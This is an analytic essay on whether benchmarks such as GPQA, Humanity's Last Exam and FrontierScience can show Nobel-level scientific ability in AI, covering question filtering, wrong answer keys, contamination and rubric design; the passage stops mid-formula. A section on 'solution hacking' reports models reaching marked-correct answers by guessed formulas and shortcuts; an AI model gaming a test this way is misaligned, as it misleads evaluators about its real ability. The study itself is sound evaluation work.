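# What benchmarks can show about Nobel-level scientific ability in AI systems

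## What it means to match a Nobel-level researcher

"Nobel-level" has become a common label for the scientific ability that AI developers expect their systems to reach. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares future systems with Nobel Prize winners in its policy documents, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, does so in two long essays. Anyone who wants to check the forecast will look first at benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score and compare AI systems. The forecast describes a kind of researcher, so what a benchmark score can show about it depends on what the forecast means. Its wording has changed from document to document in ways that affect what a test would have to show.

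### The claim and its wordings

The most exact version dates from 6 March 2025, when Anthropic (2025) answered a White House request for advice on a national AI plan. Anthropic defined "powerful AI" by four properties. One is intellectual capability "matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines", and Anthropic names mathematics, engineering, biology and computer science as examples. The other three are the abilities to use every digital interface open to a person at a desk, to work alone on complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks, and to control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. Anthropic thought that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". On the web page announcing the submission, it was firmer and expected that they "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027".

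The definition comes from Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which described a model "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. He explained that such a model could prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and produce difficult codebases from scratch. In a footnote, he defined intelligence as a general problem-solving capability that includes reasoning, learning, planning and creativity, and acknowledged that researchers dispute whether it is one thing or a collection of separate abilities.

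Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) repeats the definition and adds a thought experiment in which 50 million people appear somewhere in the world in about 2027, all "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist". Surpassing every laureate is harder than surpassing one. Fortune (2026) paraphrased this as a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners, which is a much smaller claim, because knowledge is only the part of a scientist's ability that a written exam can test. Anthropic also sets a lower bar on its general policy page, where it forecasts that within a few years AI will be "smarter than Nobel Prize winners in many fields" and able to spend days or weeks on a new scientific problem. "Many" is a weaker condition than "most", since five fields out of fifty might count as many.

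Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a prediction that is easy to confuse with these. He predicted that in April 2027 a team of humans and an AI system will make a discovery that "will subsequently get a Nobel Prize". He said this in a lecture at the University of Oxford, which the university's Human-Centered AI Lab dates to 20 May (HAI Lab, 2026), and published the text in his newsletter, *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026). One discovery in one field would make the prediction true. The system might supply a single indispensable step while its human colleagues did everything else, so it would not have to match a laureate at anything. Clark set no date for the award, so nobody could declare the forecast wrong for a long time. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic co-founder says AI-enabled breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize possible* (2026) makes an even looser claim in its headline, because a breakthrough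 can be "worthy" of the prize in someone's opinion without any committee agreeing.

According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 91% of the 1,334 Anthropic employees who answered an internal poll in August 2026 expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of 10,980 American adults in a Morning Consult survey. In a further survey of 7,613 adults in September, the public's figure was 44%. Anthropic's employees work with frontier models every day and have a stake in their success, so the gap is hard to interpret. The polls measure expectations about a discovery and are little evidence of whether a system could do a laureate's job.

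### Exams, tasks and discoveries

A test has to separate three claims that the word "match" runs together.

On the *exam reading*, a system matches a laureate if it can answer the questions a laureate can answer. Such a system might still fail at research. For example, it might correctly explain how a neutrino, a particle that passes through almost all matter without a trace, produces a flash of light when it does strike something in deep ice. It might also calculate how many flashes a detector should record in a year. But it might fail if given the detector's raw records and a month to work out which flashes came from neutrinos that originated outside the atmosphere.

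*Nobel laureates in Dubai* (Kumar, 2026) reports that Duncan Haldane, who shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Physics, told a summit there that current language models mostly repeat what people have already published. That description is already dated, at least for mathematics, where OpenAI has since published what it presents as solutions to hundreds of open questions. His point still holds for exams, because the person who writes an exam question normally knows the answer already.

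On the *task reading*, a system matches a laureate if it does research tasks as well as the laureate would, given the same time and tools. Such a system could still go for years without an important discovery. Amodei's example is particle physics, where ingenious people have produced a wide range of theories but lack the accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Amodei also expects powerful AI to take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and to run as millions of copies. If so, it would do far more work than the laureate in the same time, and an evaluator would have to decide how many attempts each side gets as well as how long each may last.

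The *discovery reading* requires only results of prize quality. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, already comes close to meeting it. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, won a share of a Nobel Prize for it in 2024, as The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* recounts. Ardem Patapoutian, a laureate in medicine whom Kumar also interviewed, said that graduate students used to spend five or six years on a structure that AlphaFold delivers within minutes. Yet AlphaFold takes in a protein's sequence and returns a structure. It cannot take a chemistry exam or plan an experiment, so it fails both of the other readings. People chose the problem, built the program and decided how to check its output.

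Anthropic's 2025 definition fits the task reading best, since it pairs a laureate's intellect with weeks of independent work and control of laboratory equipment. For biology, Amodei explicitly proposes a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, has robots or people run them, and invents new methods of measurement. He rejects the picture of AI as a tool for analysing data. Clark's forecast fits the discovery reading. None of Anthropic's own documents defines the level by exam answers alone, although exams are the easiest of the three to set and mark.

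### What the prize rewards

Nobel committees in the sciences honour particular discoveries rather than ranking candidates by ability. Francis Halzen won the 2026 physics prize for discovering neutrinos of cosmic origin using IceCube, an observatory with 5,484 optical detectors deep in the Antarctic ice. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Nobel de Física Francis Halzen foi um pioneiro no uso da IA* (2026), the work took 35 years and 250 million dollars from the US National Science Foundation. Halzen proposed using neural networks to analyse detector data as early as 1991, and he credits machine learning with finally allowing his team to pick out the Milky Way. Anyone testing whether an AI system "matches Halzen" would have to specify which part of this they meant: the physics, the decision to look for neutrinos at the South Pole, the decades of persuading a funder, or the data analysis.

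Nobel recognition is often slow. Peter Higgs published his work on the Higgs boson in 1964 and received the prize in 2013. This delay makes Clark's forecast hard to check, and it is one reason to ask a system to rediscover a breakthrough that science has already accepted, as in the so-called Einstein test. The delay also complicates comparisons with living laureates, because "Nobel-level" could refer to a physicist's ability when choosing the problem at 47 or when taking a test at 82.

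Luck also affects who wins a Nobel Prize. The few winners come from a great many researchers, including able people who worked just as hard on problems that came to nothing. Kumar quotes Haldane's view that the best discoveries "are often unexpected, accidental discoveries". But in biology, a tiny number of researchers make most of the major discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which Amodei takes as a sign of skill rather than random search. He adds that many discoveries could have been made years earlier. For example, biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool for editing genes.

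Repeat winners are some evidence that researchers differ in skill, but early success also brings money, good students and first use of new instruments, which would produce repeat winners even if skill were evenly spread. The CRISPR example seems stronger. If it does show a shortage of skill, the scarce skill was seeing that a known curiosity was worth pursuing, and a test that supplies the question doesn't measure that skill.

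There is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, computer science or engineering, which are three of the four disciplines that Anthropic names. Computer scientists sometimes win in another field, as Geoffrey Hinton did in physics in 2024, but there are no mathematics laureates to compare a system with. An evaluator could use winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known award in mathematics, instead, and would then be testing a reasonable interpretation of Anthropic's claim. Taken literally, the claim might require only that a system do mathematics better than a laureate in medicine does, which is a much easier standard to meet. The phrase "across most disciplines" is ambiguous in the same way, since a chemist with a Nobel Prize may know no more about engineering than any other educated person.

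Whether an AI system could receive the prize is a separate question, and laureates disagree about it. *AI 발전하더라도 인간 역할은 변함 없어* (유, 2026), a report for the Korean daily Seoul Shinmun, describes an exchange at a Nobel Prize Dialogue in Seoul in September. Brian Schmidt, a physics laureate, said that science would enter a completely different era once AI could pose questions and pursue them, but that an AI could not win the prize. Craig Mello, a laureate in medicine, replied that the prize honours discoveries, so perhaps an AI could win. On Schmidt's view, a system could do everything a laureate does and never win, so the absence of an AI laureate would not be evidence against Nobel-level ability.

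### The vocabulary of testing

Suppose some chemists want to know how good AI systems are at organic synthesis, which means building complicated molecules from simpler ones. They write 200 problems and give one point for each success. This is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Some problems ask for the main product of a reaction, and the chemists mark each response against an *answer key* that contains the right molecule. Others ask for a way to make a certain drug in fewer than ten steps. Many routes could work, so the chemists write a *rubric*, a list of separately scored conditions that a good answer should meet. One condition might be that every starting material can be bought, and another that no step destroys what an earlier step built. Marking thousands of routes by hand is slow, so the chemists may use a *model judge*, an AI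 system that scores another system's answers, here by checking each route against the rubric.

A score of 140 out of 200 means little without a *human baseline*, which is the score a specified group of people gets on the same tasks under stated time limits and with stated tools. Professors with a day for each problem and a full library would probably set a much higher baseline than thirty doctoral students with ten minutes a problem and no internet.

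Scores can also become uninformative. *Contamination* is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data or in material it can look up. This can happen when the chemists take a reaction from a popular textbook. *Saturation* occurs when the top systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. If five systems all score between 196 and 199, the differences may be due to mistakes in the answer key.

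The chemists might test a model that simply replies or an *agent*, a model that works in a loop with tools such as code, files and web search. An agent could look up similar reactions, run a program to estimate the yield, abandon its first route and try another. That is closer to how chemists work, but it still falls short of *research judgement*, which means skill in choosing a problem, framing a hypothesis, designing a test, weighing evidence, and deciding when to revise or stop. A chemist who gets a third of the yield she expected must decide whether to repeat the reaction, suspect the reagents, or drop the original plan and investigate an odd by-product. The 200 problems don't require such decisions, because each comes with its question already chosen.

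*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score supports the claim about ability that people base on it. A score of 190 on the reaction problems would be good evidence that a system knows how common reactions turn out, but weak evidence that it could run a synthesis laboratory.

### From a score to the claim

To get from a benchmark result to Anthropic's definition, one needs four premises:

1. The score is accurate.
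2. The score reflects the skill that the benchmark's designers intended to test.
3. That skill is one that laureates have, and the system has it to at least the same degree.
4. The result holds across most disciplines.

The conclusion needs all four premises, so moderate doubts about each add up. If an evaluator gave each premise an 80% chance of being true and treated them as independent, the chance that all four are true would be about 41%. If any premise is false, this score fails to establish the forecast, though the forecast could still be true.

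Wrong answer keys, lenient model judges, contamination, and developers reporting only the best of many runs can all make a benchmark score inaccurate. Careful checking can mostly fix these problems. But even when every answer is marked correctly, the score may not reflect scientific ability. A system might identify the right molecule without working through the chemistry, by eliminating badly written alternatives or matching the question to a familiar one.

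The third premise requires a skill at which laureates stand out and a measurement of how well they perform at it. Many of their skills are common. A chemistry laureate can balance an equation, but so can a schoolchild, so matching her at that task is not evidence that a system has the abilities that set her apart. The direct method would be to use laureates as the human baseline and give them the same problems, hours and tools as the system. If the baseline is doctoral students, an evaluator can show that a system beats doctoral students, but must then assume how much better a laureate would have done. She might do no better than the students on short questions outside her specialty, but could do far better on a problem that takes a year and has no agreed starting point.

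A strong result in chemistry is some evidence about ability in biology if a single general ability underlies success in different sciences, which is the dispute Amodei set aside in his footnote. If there are many separate abilities, each science needs its own test. The sciences also differ in how fast anyone can check an answer. A computer can verify a formal proof or run code almost at once, whereas experiments on cells and animals, as Amodei points out, can't be rushed and sometimes take months. Evidence will therefore tend to accumulate soonest in mathematics and programming, neither of which has a Nobel Prize.

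## Exams with fixed answers: GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam

GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) are written exams marked against an answer key. GPQA covers biology, physics and chemistry, while HLE covers more than a hundred subjects. They are most relevant when "Nobel-level" is taken to mean performance on exams. The meaning of a score depends on how the designers chose the questions.

### How specialists wrote GPQA

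David Rein and colleagues (2023) tried to fill *GPQA* with questions that a specialist could answer but a clever outsider could not, even with a search engine. They wanted the questions mainly for studying how people can supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors, rather than for measuring research ability. They hired 61 contractors who had or were pursuing PhDs.

A contractor wrote a multiple-choice question with four options and explained the correct answer. Another specialist in the same field answered it and gave feedback, and the writer revised it. A third specialist then answered the new version. Finally, three people with similar training in other fields attempted the question, using anything on the web except AI assistants. Writers earned bonuses when specialists answered correctly and outsiders did not.

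The specialists got 65% right, or 74% excluding clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. The outsiders spent more than half an hour on a typical question and got 34%, compared with the 25% expected from blind guessing. This human baseline is unusually informative because it suggests that the questions require training that an afternoon of searching can't replace. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, scored 39%.

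Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions on which both specialists agreed with the answer key and at most one of the three outsiders chose the right answer. Specialists averaged about 81% on these questions and outsiders about 22%. Neither figure is a fair baseline, since Rein and colleagues used the same people's answers to select the questions. The outsiders did worse than blind guessing only because the subset leaves out most of the questions they got right.

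In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 96% on GPQA Diamond. That is well above the score of the specialists, who each answered questions only in their own field. The specialists were doctoral students and PhD holders rather than Nobel laureates.

### How much a few questions matter

A score of 96% on 198 questions means 190 correct answers and eight wrong ones. If the questions are a random sample of all the questions specialists might have written, the standard error is √(0.96 × 0.04 / 198), or about 1.4 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 2.7 points either way. GPT-6 Astra could easily score 94% or 98% on a much larger exam of the same kind.

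Each question is worth half a point, so a system with 94% is only four questions behind the leader. Because both systems answered the same questions, it is better to compare them only on those that one got right and the other got wrong. If there were four such questions and the leader got them all right, this would still be weak evidence of a real difference, because one of two equally good systems would get all four by chance one time in eight.

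Wrong answer keys affect scores by a similar amount. If six of the 198 keys were wrong, a system that always gave the right answer would score 97%. A system that scored 99% would have to match at least four of the wrong keys, which would suggest it had seen them in training. GPQA Diamond is therefore close to saturation, and differences of a point or two between leading systems are little evidence of differences in their ability in chemistry or physics.

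### Humanity's Last Exam and its filter

The Center for AI Safety, a research group, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, organised HLE because leading systems already scored above 90% on older exams. Nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). Most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship to anyone whose question they accepted.

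Each question in Humanity's Last Exam needed a written solution and a short answer that a computer could check. About a quarter of the 2,500 public questions are multiple choice with at least five options, and 41% are mathematics. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks for the types of ring-forming reaction in a three-step route to a natural product.

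Humanity's Last Exam tested each submitted question on the leading models of 2024 before any person reviewed it. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted every question, and two further OpenAI models attempted those without images. A short-answer question went forward only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could still go forward if one model answered correctly, because that model might have guessed. The software logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this stage. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped the writers improve these questions, and the organisers and trained experts made the final selection. The organisers also kept a private set of questions to detect systems that had merely learned the public ones.

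This filter makes the first HLE scores low by construction. Suppose a system can answer 9,000 of 10,000 difficult questions. If an organiser keeps only the 1,000 it fails, the system will score about zero on the resulting exam, even though it can answer 90% of the original questions.

| System | Used in the filter? | First HLE score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Yes | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Yes | 4.1% |
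| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | Yes | 4.6% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | Yes | 8.0% |
| Grok 2 (xAI) | No | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | No | 8.5% (text only) |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | No | 13.4% (text only) |

The models used to filter the questions scored above zero because a model's answers vary from one run to the next and some guesses are correct. Grok 2, which was not used in the filter, scored about as low, so the questions were also hard for other systems of that generation. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design" and warn against reading much into small changes near zero.

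Later gains on HLE are too large for the filter to explain. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Nature version of the HLE paper, gives 25.3% for GPT-5. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic launched in September 2026, scored 61.4% on the text-only questions. Contamination may account for some of the rise, since anyone can download the public questions.

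HLE has no human baseline like GPQA's. Whoever wrote a question can answer it, but a chemistry laureate would probably fail almost all the questions on Biblical Hebrew and category theory. If "matching a laureate" meant equalling a laureate's score on the whole exam, current systems would almost certainly have done it already. Comparing their chemistry scores with a chemist's would be more useful, but the HLE papers don't include that comparison.

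### Wrong answer keys

A filter that keeps the questions models fail will also keep questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one of these correctly is marked wrong. Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys and that models correctly answer 80% of the sound ones. Out of 100 submissions, the filter would keep all five faulty questions and 19 of the 95 sound ones, so 21% of the questions kept would be faulty.

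Human reviewers could have caught these, but the organisers did not expect them to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, later audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with its own literature-searching agent and independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

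The organisers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions. Experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers after several reviewers had looked at each question and its author had replied. The figure would have been 25% if one reviewer's objection had been enough to count a question. Phan and colleagues estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set, based on an audit of a sample of 200 questions after an earlier round of corrections. They also paid people to report errors and announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating.

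An answer key that contradicts the literature could still be right, because some contributors wrote questions from their own unpublished experiments. But if 15% of the keys are wrong, a perfect system would score about 85%, and Claude Opus 5.5's 61.4% would be closer to the maximum than it looks. That effect would be much larger than the sampling margin, which is only about two points on roughly 2,150 text-only questions. Adding questions would shrink the margin but would not correct wrong keys.

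The most thorough attempt at correction is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Outside specialists checked each question, and the researchers compared the answer keys with eight attempts by leading models. Where they suspected a fixable fault, two expert teams independently proposed repairs and in-house experts settled the final version. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Many revisions changed only the written solution, which does not affect scores, so not all 1,143 revised questions had wrong answer keys.

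One of the wrong answer keys concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question was how often the target accepts a word when both are the same model. The key's answer was less than 100% of the time, on the grounds that different hardware routines produce slightly different numbers. But the acceptance rule compares the two models' probabilities, which are identical by assumption, so the correct answer is exactly 100%.

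Correcting the errors raised the scores of the systems tested by about 8 to 11 points. GPT-5.2 went from 33.4% to 43.3% overall, and from 14.4% to 52.5% on the questions where Zhai and colleagues had changed the wording or the answer key. Among the seven systems with published before-and-after figures, none overtook another. The errors therefore seem to matter little for ranking systems, but much more for measuring how good a system is, which a claim of Nobel-level ability requires. The corrected scores may be somewhat too high, because Zhai and colleagues used the models' own answers to help identify suspicious keys.

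Correction also changes HLE's results on overconfidence. Systems taking HLE report their confidence in each answer, and the early systems reported high confidence in answers that were mostly wrong. GPT-5.2's calibration error, a measure of the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 on the corrected questions. The wrong keys had made the system look worse than it was, because it had often been confident in correct answers that were marked wrong. Calibration is one of the few aspects of research judgement that an exam can measure, since a researcher must know how far to trust a conclusion.

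### Correct answers reached by shortcuts

A system can also answer correctly without using the skill the question was meant to test. One way to detect this in multiple-choice exams is to show the system only the options. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in such exams, gives an example in which the options include a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might pick the can because soda is the only drink, which is a shortcut. Or it might work out that the question is about recycling, which more or less amounts to answering it as intended. The toolkit therefore reports a shortcut only when models choose correctly from the options alone and infer a different question from the real one.

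Short-answer questions allow other shortcuts. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, define *solution hacking* as reaching the correct answer while replacing an essential step with a strategy that specialists would not accept as exercising the skill being tested. A valid but unusual method doesn't count as a hack, and neither does trying every possibility if the solver shows that no case is missing. Recalling a likely compound and checking that it fits one piece of the data does count, because other compounds might also fit. Two-thirds of the hacks in physics were guessed formulas, and most of those in chemistry were guessed answers.

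To measure how common this is, they had 21 specialists label 300 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with one specialist per solution. The specialists labelled 35% as hacked. The researchers then built a model judge from three AI systems that vote, and tuned it on part of the labelled set. The judge agreed with the specialists 75% of the time. It found 61% of the hacked solutions and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean ones.

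The judge then examined 3,528 solutions by eleven models to competition problems and HLE questions, as well as solutions to a separate set of textbook problems. It flagged 2.2% of solutions to the textbook problems, 28.3% of those to the competition problems and 37.4% of those to the HLE questions. Among answers marked correct, it flagged 44.1% of those by GPT-4.1, an older model included as a weak reference, but only 8.2% of those by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. When the researchers removed flagged answers, GPT-5.5's score fell from 48.1% to 38.0%, putting it behind Kimi K3, whose score fell from 46.9% to 41.7%.

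Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, because the judges missed more hacks in the labelled sample than they falsely reported. That inference seems too strong, because the researchers deliberately put many suspicious solutions in the sample. With the same error rates, the judges would overcount hacks wherever the true share was below about 30%, which could well be the case for the better models. The comparison between models is also uneven. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was one of the three judges, so only the other two voted on its solutions, and both had to agree to flag one. These flaws are too small to explain the increase from textbook problems to HLE, but they may make the exact percentages unreliable.

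One of the paper's own examples also shows that the label can be debatable. A problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried primes near it until six of them multiplied to the right number. The paper counts this as a hack because the model searched for the answer instead of deriving it from number theory. But every whole number has only one prime factorisation, so checking the product proved the answer correct, and a working mathematician would probably use the same method.

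In a more revealing experiment, three strong models were told not to use shortcuts and were allowed to decline to answer. Under the strictest of four instructions, the share of flagged solutions fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were both correct and unflagged fell slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%. It should have risen if the models could properly solve the problems on which they had used shortcuts. The instruction also led them to decline some physics problems that they had previously solved without a shortcut. On the easier math competition problems, however, one version of the instruction raised the share of correct, unflagged answers from 51.9% to 56.2%.

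HLE's format helps explain the result, because integers and names are easy to guess and check. The judge flagged 42% of solutions to HLE's mathematics questions, compared with 16% on PHYBench, a hard physics exam whose answers are formulas. The short answers that make HLE easy for a computer to mark may therefore also make it easier to hack. Guessing is a normal part of research too, but researchers have no answer key and must find another way to check their guesses. The experiments were run before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were released, so it is unknown how far those models' scores depend on shortcuts.

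### The good student objection

Better answer keys and closer marking could fix most of these faults, but another objection would apply even to a flawless exam. In *The Einstein AI model*, Thomas Wolf (2025) argues that exams measure what makes a good student, who may still be a poor researcher. Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was responding to Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. He recalls being a straight-A student who could predict exam questions, then discovering during his PhD that he was a mediocre researcher who could not invent anything that wasn't already in a book. He names HLE and FrontierMath, an exam of very hard mathematics problems, as tests that someone like him would excel at.

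An exam candidate is given a question and knows that it has an answer short enough to mark, so it makes sense to keep trying until something fits. A researcher often has to decide whether to spend another year on a problem without knowing whether it has a solution. Wolf thinks that the greatest advances come from questions that nobody had thought of or dared to ask. He later compared this with Go, saying that mastering the rules is impressive but inventing the game would be harder (Fortune, 2025).

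An answer key also rewards agreement with what experts currently believe. An examiner in 1980 who asked for the usual cause of stomach ulcers might have marked "excess acid" as correct and "a bacterium" as wrong. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize for showing that the cause was a bacterium. HLE requires answers that specialists in the field accept, so a system would also lose marks for a correct answer that they did not yet accept.

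Wolf's evidence about people is weaker than his point about exams. He mentions that Einstein failed his first entrance exam for the Zurich polytechnic, but Einstein was only 16 and got in the following year. One straight-A student who struggled at research shows that exam ability isn't sufficient, which few would dispute. Wolf also overstates the need for new questions. Biologists had wanted to predict the shapes of proteins for decades before AlphaFold, so the 2024 prize rewarded an answer to a question that everybody in the field already knew. The work was valuable because nobody had the answer, and an exam with an answer key can't reproduce that condition. Even FrontierScience, which draws its problems from research, needs a standard for marking answers.

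It is partly right to reply to Wolf that research requires broad knowledge and long chains of reasoning, so a system that fails exams can't be ready for research. GPT-4's 39% on GPQA in 2023 was good evidence that it could not match specialists across three sciences, because those specialists need the knowledge that GPQA tests. A low score on HLE is weaker evidence, since a Nobel-winning chemist doesn't need to know about hummingbird tendons. AlphaFold can't take an exam, so on the discovery reading a low score might mean nothing.

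Where the reply holds, a low score is much more informative than a high one. Suppose that 95% of systems capable of laureate-level research would score above 90% on GPQA Diamond, and that 60% of incapable systems would too. A score below 90% would then divide the odds that a system is capable by eight, while a score above 90% would multiply them by only about 1.6. HLE's organisers seem to agree that a high score is weak evidence, since Phan and colleagues wrote that it "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities". In 2023, a low GPQA score could still give a strong reason to doubt that a system was ready for research. GPT-6 Astra's 96% removes that reason, and a higher score on the same 198 questions could not add much.

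## Problems drawn from research: FrontierScience and the Scientific Discovery Evaluation

Testing the task reading requires problems like those scientists meet in their own work. OpenAI's FrontierScience is a set of such problems written by working scientists, with marks for the steps of a solution as well as its conclusion. The Scientific Discovery Evaluation (SDE), from the Hangzhou company Deep Principle and more than twenty universities, breaks whole research projects into questions.

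### How OpenAI built FrontierScience

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has two tracks, both covering physics, chemistry and biology. For the olympiad track, 42 former medallists and national coaches wrote problems at least as hard as those in the international science olympiads for school students. Each has a short answer, such as a number, a formula or the name of a process. For the research track, 45 doctoral candidates, postdoctoral researchers and professors wrote sub-problems of the kind they might need to solve during a project. Each was supposed to take at least three to five hours to solve, but this figure is rough because the instructions to writers give the same range as the time needed to "draft" a problem.

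Other experts reviewed every problem. From more than 500 olympiad and 200 research problems, OpenAI published 100 olympiad problems and 60 research problems. It kept the rest private to help detect contamination. The 60 research problems are split equally among the three sciences.

The writers also tested drafts on OpenAI's internal models. They had to change any olympiad problem that a model solved, and they discarded or largely rewrote any research problem on which a model scored highly. As with Humanity's Last Exam, this filter necessarily lowers the first scores, and Wang and colleagues expect it to disadvantage OpenAI's models most.

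Each research problem has a rubric worth ten points, and an answer passes if it earns at least seven. GPT-5 grades the answers, with instructions to follow the rubric even if the rubric seems wrong.

### One problem and its rubric

OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark, *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025), includes a marked answer to a chemistry problem about phthalocyanines, ring-shaped molecules common in blue and green dyes. The problem is to explain how modifying certain nitrogen atoms in a nickel phthalocyanine changes the molecule's behaviour, how chemists make such modifications, and how the properties depend on the number of electrons shared around the ring. OpenAI shows six of the rubric's items, each worth one point.

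| Item | What earns the full point | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional synthesis | Explaining that one step forms all the nitrogen bridges at once, which leaves little control over them | 1 |
| New synthesis | Describing how sulfur compounds called thiolates help join four units, and why the size of the accompanying metal ion matters | 0 |
| Magnetic spectra | Linking the signals to the electronic structure of rings with 16 and 17 shared electrons | 0.5 |
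| Electrochemistry | Explaining how the 16- and 17-electron rings convert into each other and into the 18-electron form | 0.5 |
| Light absorption | Explaining why the 16-electron ring absorbs weakly and the 17-electron ring absorbs in the near infrared | 0.5 |
| Reactivity | Describing how the 16-electron ring reacts with hydroxide and hydrazine, and why | 0 |

The sample answer earned 2.5 of these six points. Even full marks on the other four would have brought it only to 6.5, below the passing score.

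Much of this marking is fair, because the answer is vague and speculates about rings with 20 or 22 shared electrons. But the problem never mentions thiolates, metal ions of different sizes, or rings with 16 or 17 electrons. A good chemist could reason about electron counts in general, but couldn't deduce which method of synthesis the problem's writer had in mind. Five of the six items depend on that method or on the particular rings it produces, so a chemist who happened to know the work would have a large advantage. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's guidelines for problem writers, who were told to include all necessary background and to test problem solving rather than recent knowledge.

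Another published problem is to explain how a mild base and an oxidant turn one polymer into another. The rubric gives one point for proposing that the base and the oxidant first form a "charge-transfer complex", and another for explaining how the complex starts the reaction. The rubric describes this mechanism as "proposed". A researcher who suggested a different plausible mechanism and an experiment to decide between the two would earn neither point, though her answer might show better research judgement.

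### Scores since December 2025

In the first results, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad track and passed 25% of the research problems. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% on the olympiad track, and the older GPT-5 tied with GPT-5.2 on the research track. Wang and colleagues averaged 20 runs for each olympiad score and 30 for each research score, and did not let the models browse the web.

The research scores have since more than doubled. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported 33.0% for GPT-5.4, and The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding reasoning and computer use* lists 36.7% for the more powerful GPT-5.4 Pro. The later figures come from *Apodex 1.1*, an August 2026 report in which the Apodex Team evaluates its own system of AI agents.

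| System | Research problems passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 36.7% |
| Seed2.1-Deep-Think (ByteDance) | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | 55.0% |
| Apodex 1.1, one agent | 55.0% |
| Apodex 1.1, team of agents | 63.3% |

These scores aren't strictly comparable. Apodex's agents use tools, whereas GPT-5.2 had no web access, and an agent that can search the web could in principle find the problems and rubrics that OpenAI published. The Apodex Team also says it turns its system's benchmark errors into new training tasks. If FrontierScience was among those benchmarks, some of the gain comes from practice for the test. The 63.3% score represents 38 passes on 60 problems, with a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Still, a rise from 25% to 55% or more in eight months is too large to be due to chance.

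### Why the two tracks differ

The gap between GPT-5.2's scores of 77% and 25% may mean that systems can solve well-defined problems but lack research judgement. It could also have at least three other causes: the pass threshold, harder content and ambiguous rubrics. OpenAI's conclusion was milder, that its models could already help with structured reasoning but needed much more work on open-ended thinking.

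A pass threshold can make a moderate shortfall look like almost total failure. Suppose every answer a system gives earns six out of ten points. Its average score is 60%, but its pass rate at a threshold of seven is zero. If every answer improved by one point, the average would rise to 70% and the pass rate to 100%.

Apodex's results show a smaller version of this effect. The single agent averaged 6.7 points out of ten per problem and the team averaged 6.9, but the team's pass rate was more than eight percentage points higher.

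A rough model can estimate how many points GPT-5.2 earned. Suppose a rubric has ten one-point items and a system earns each independently with probability *p*. Its chance of passing is then the chance of earning seven, eight, nine or ten of them:

P(pass) = Σ C(10, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 7, 8, 9, 10.

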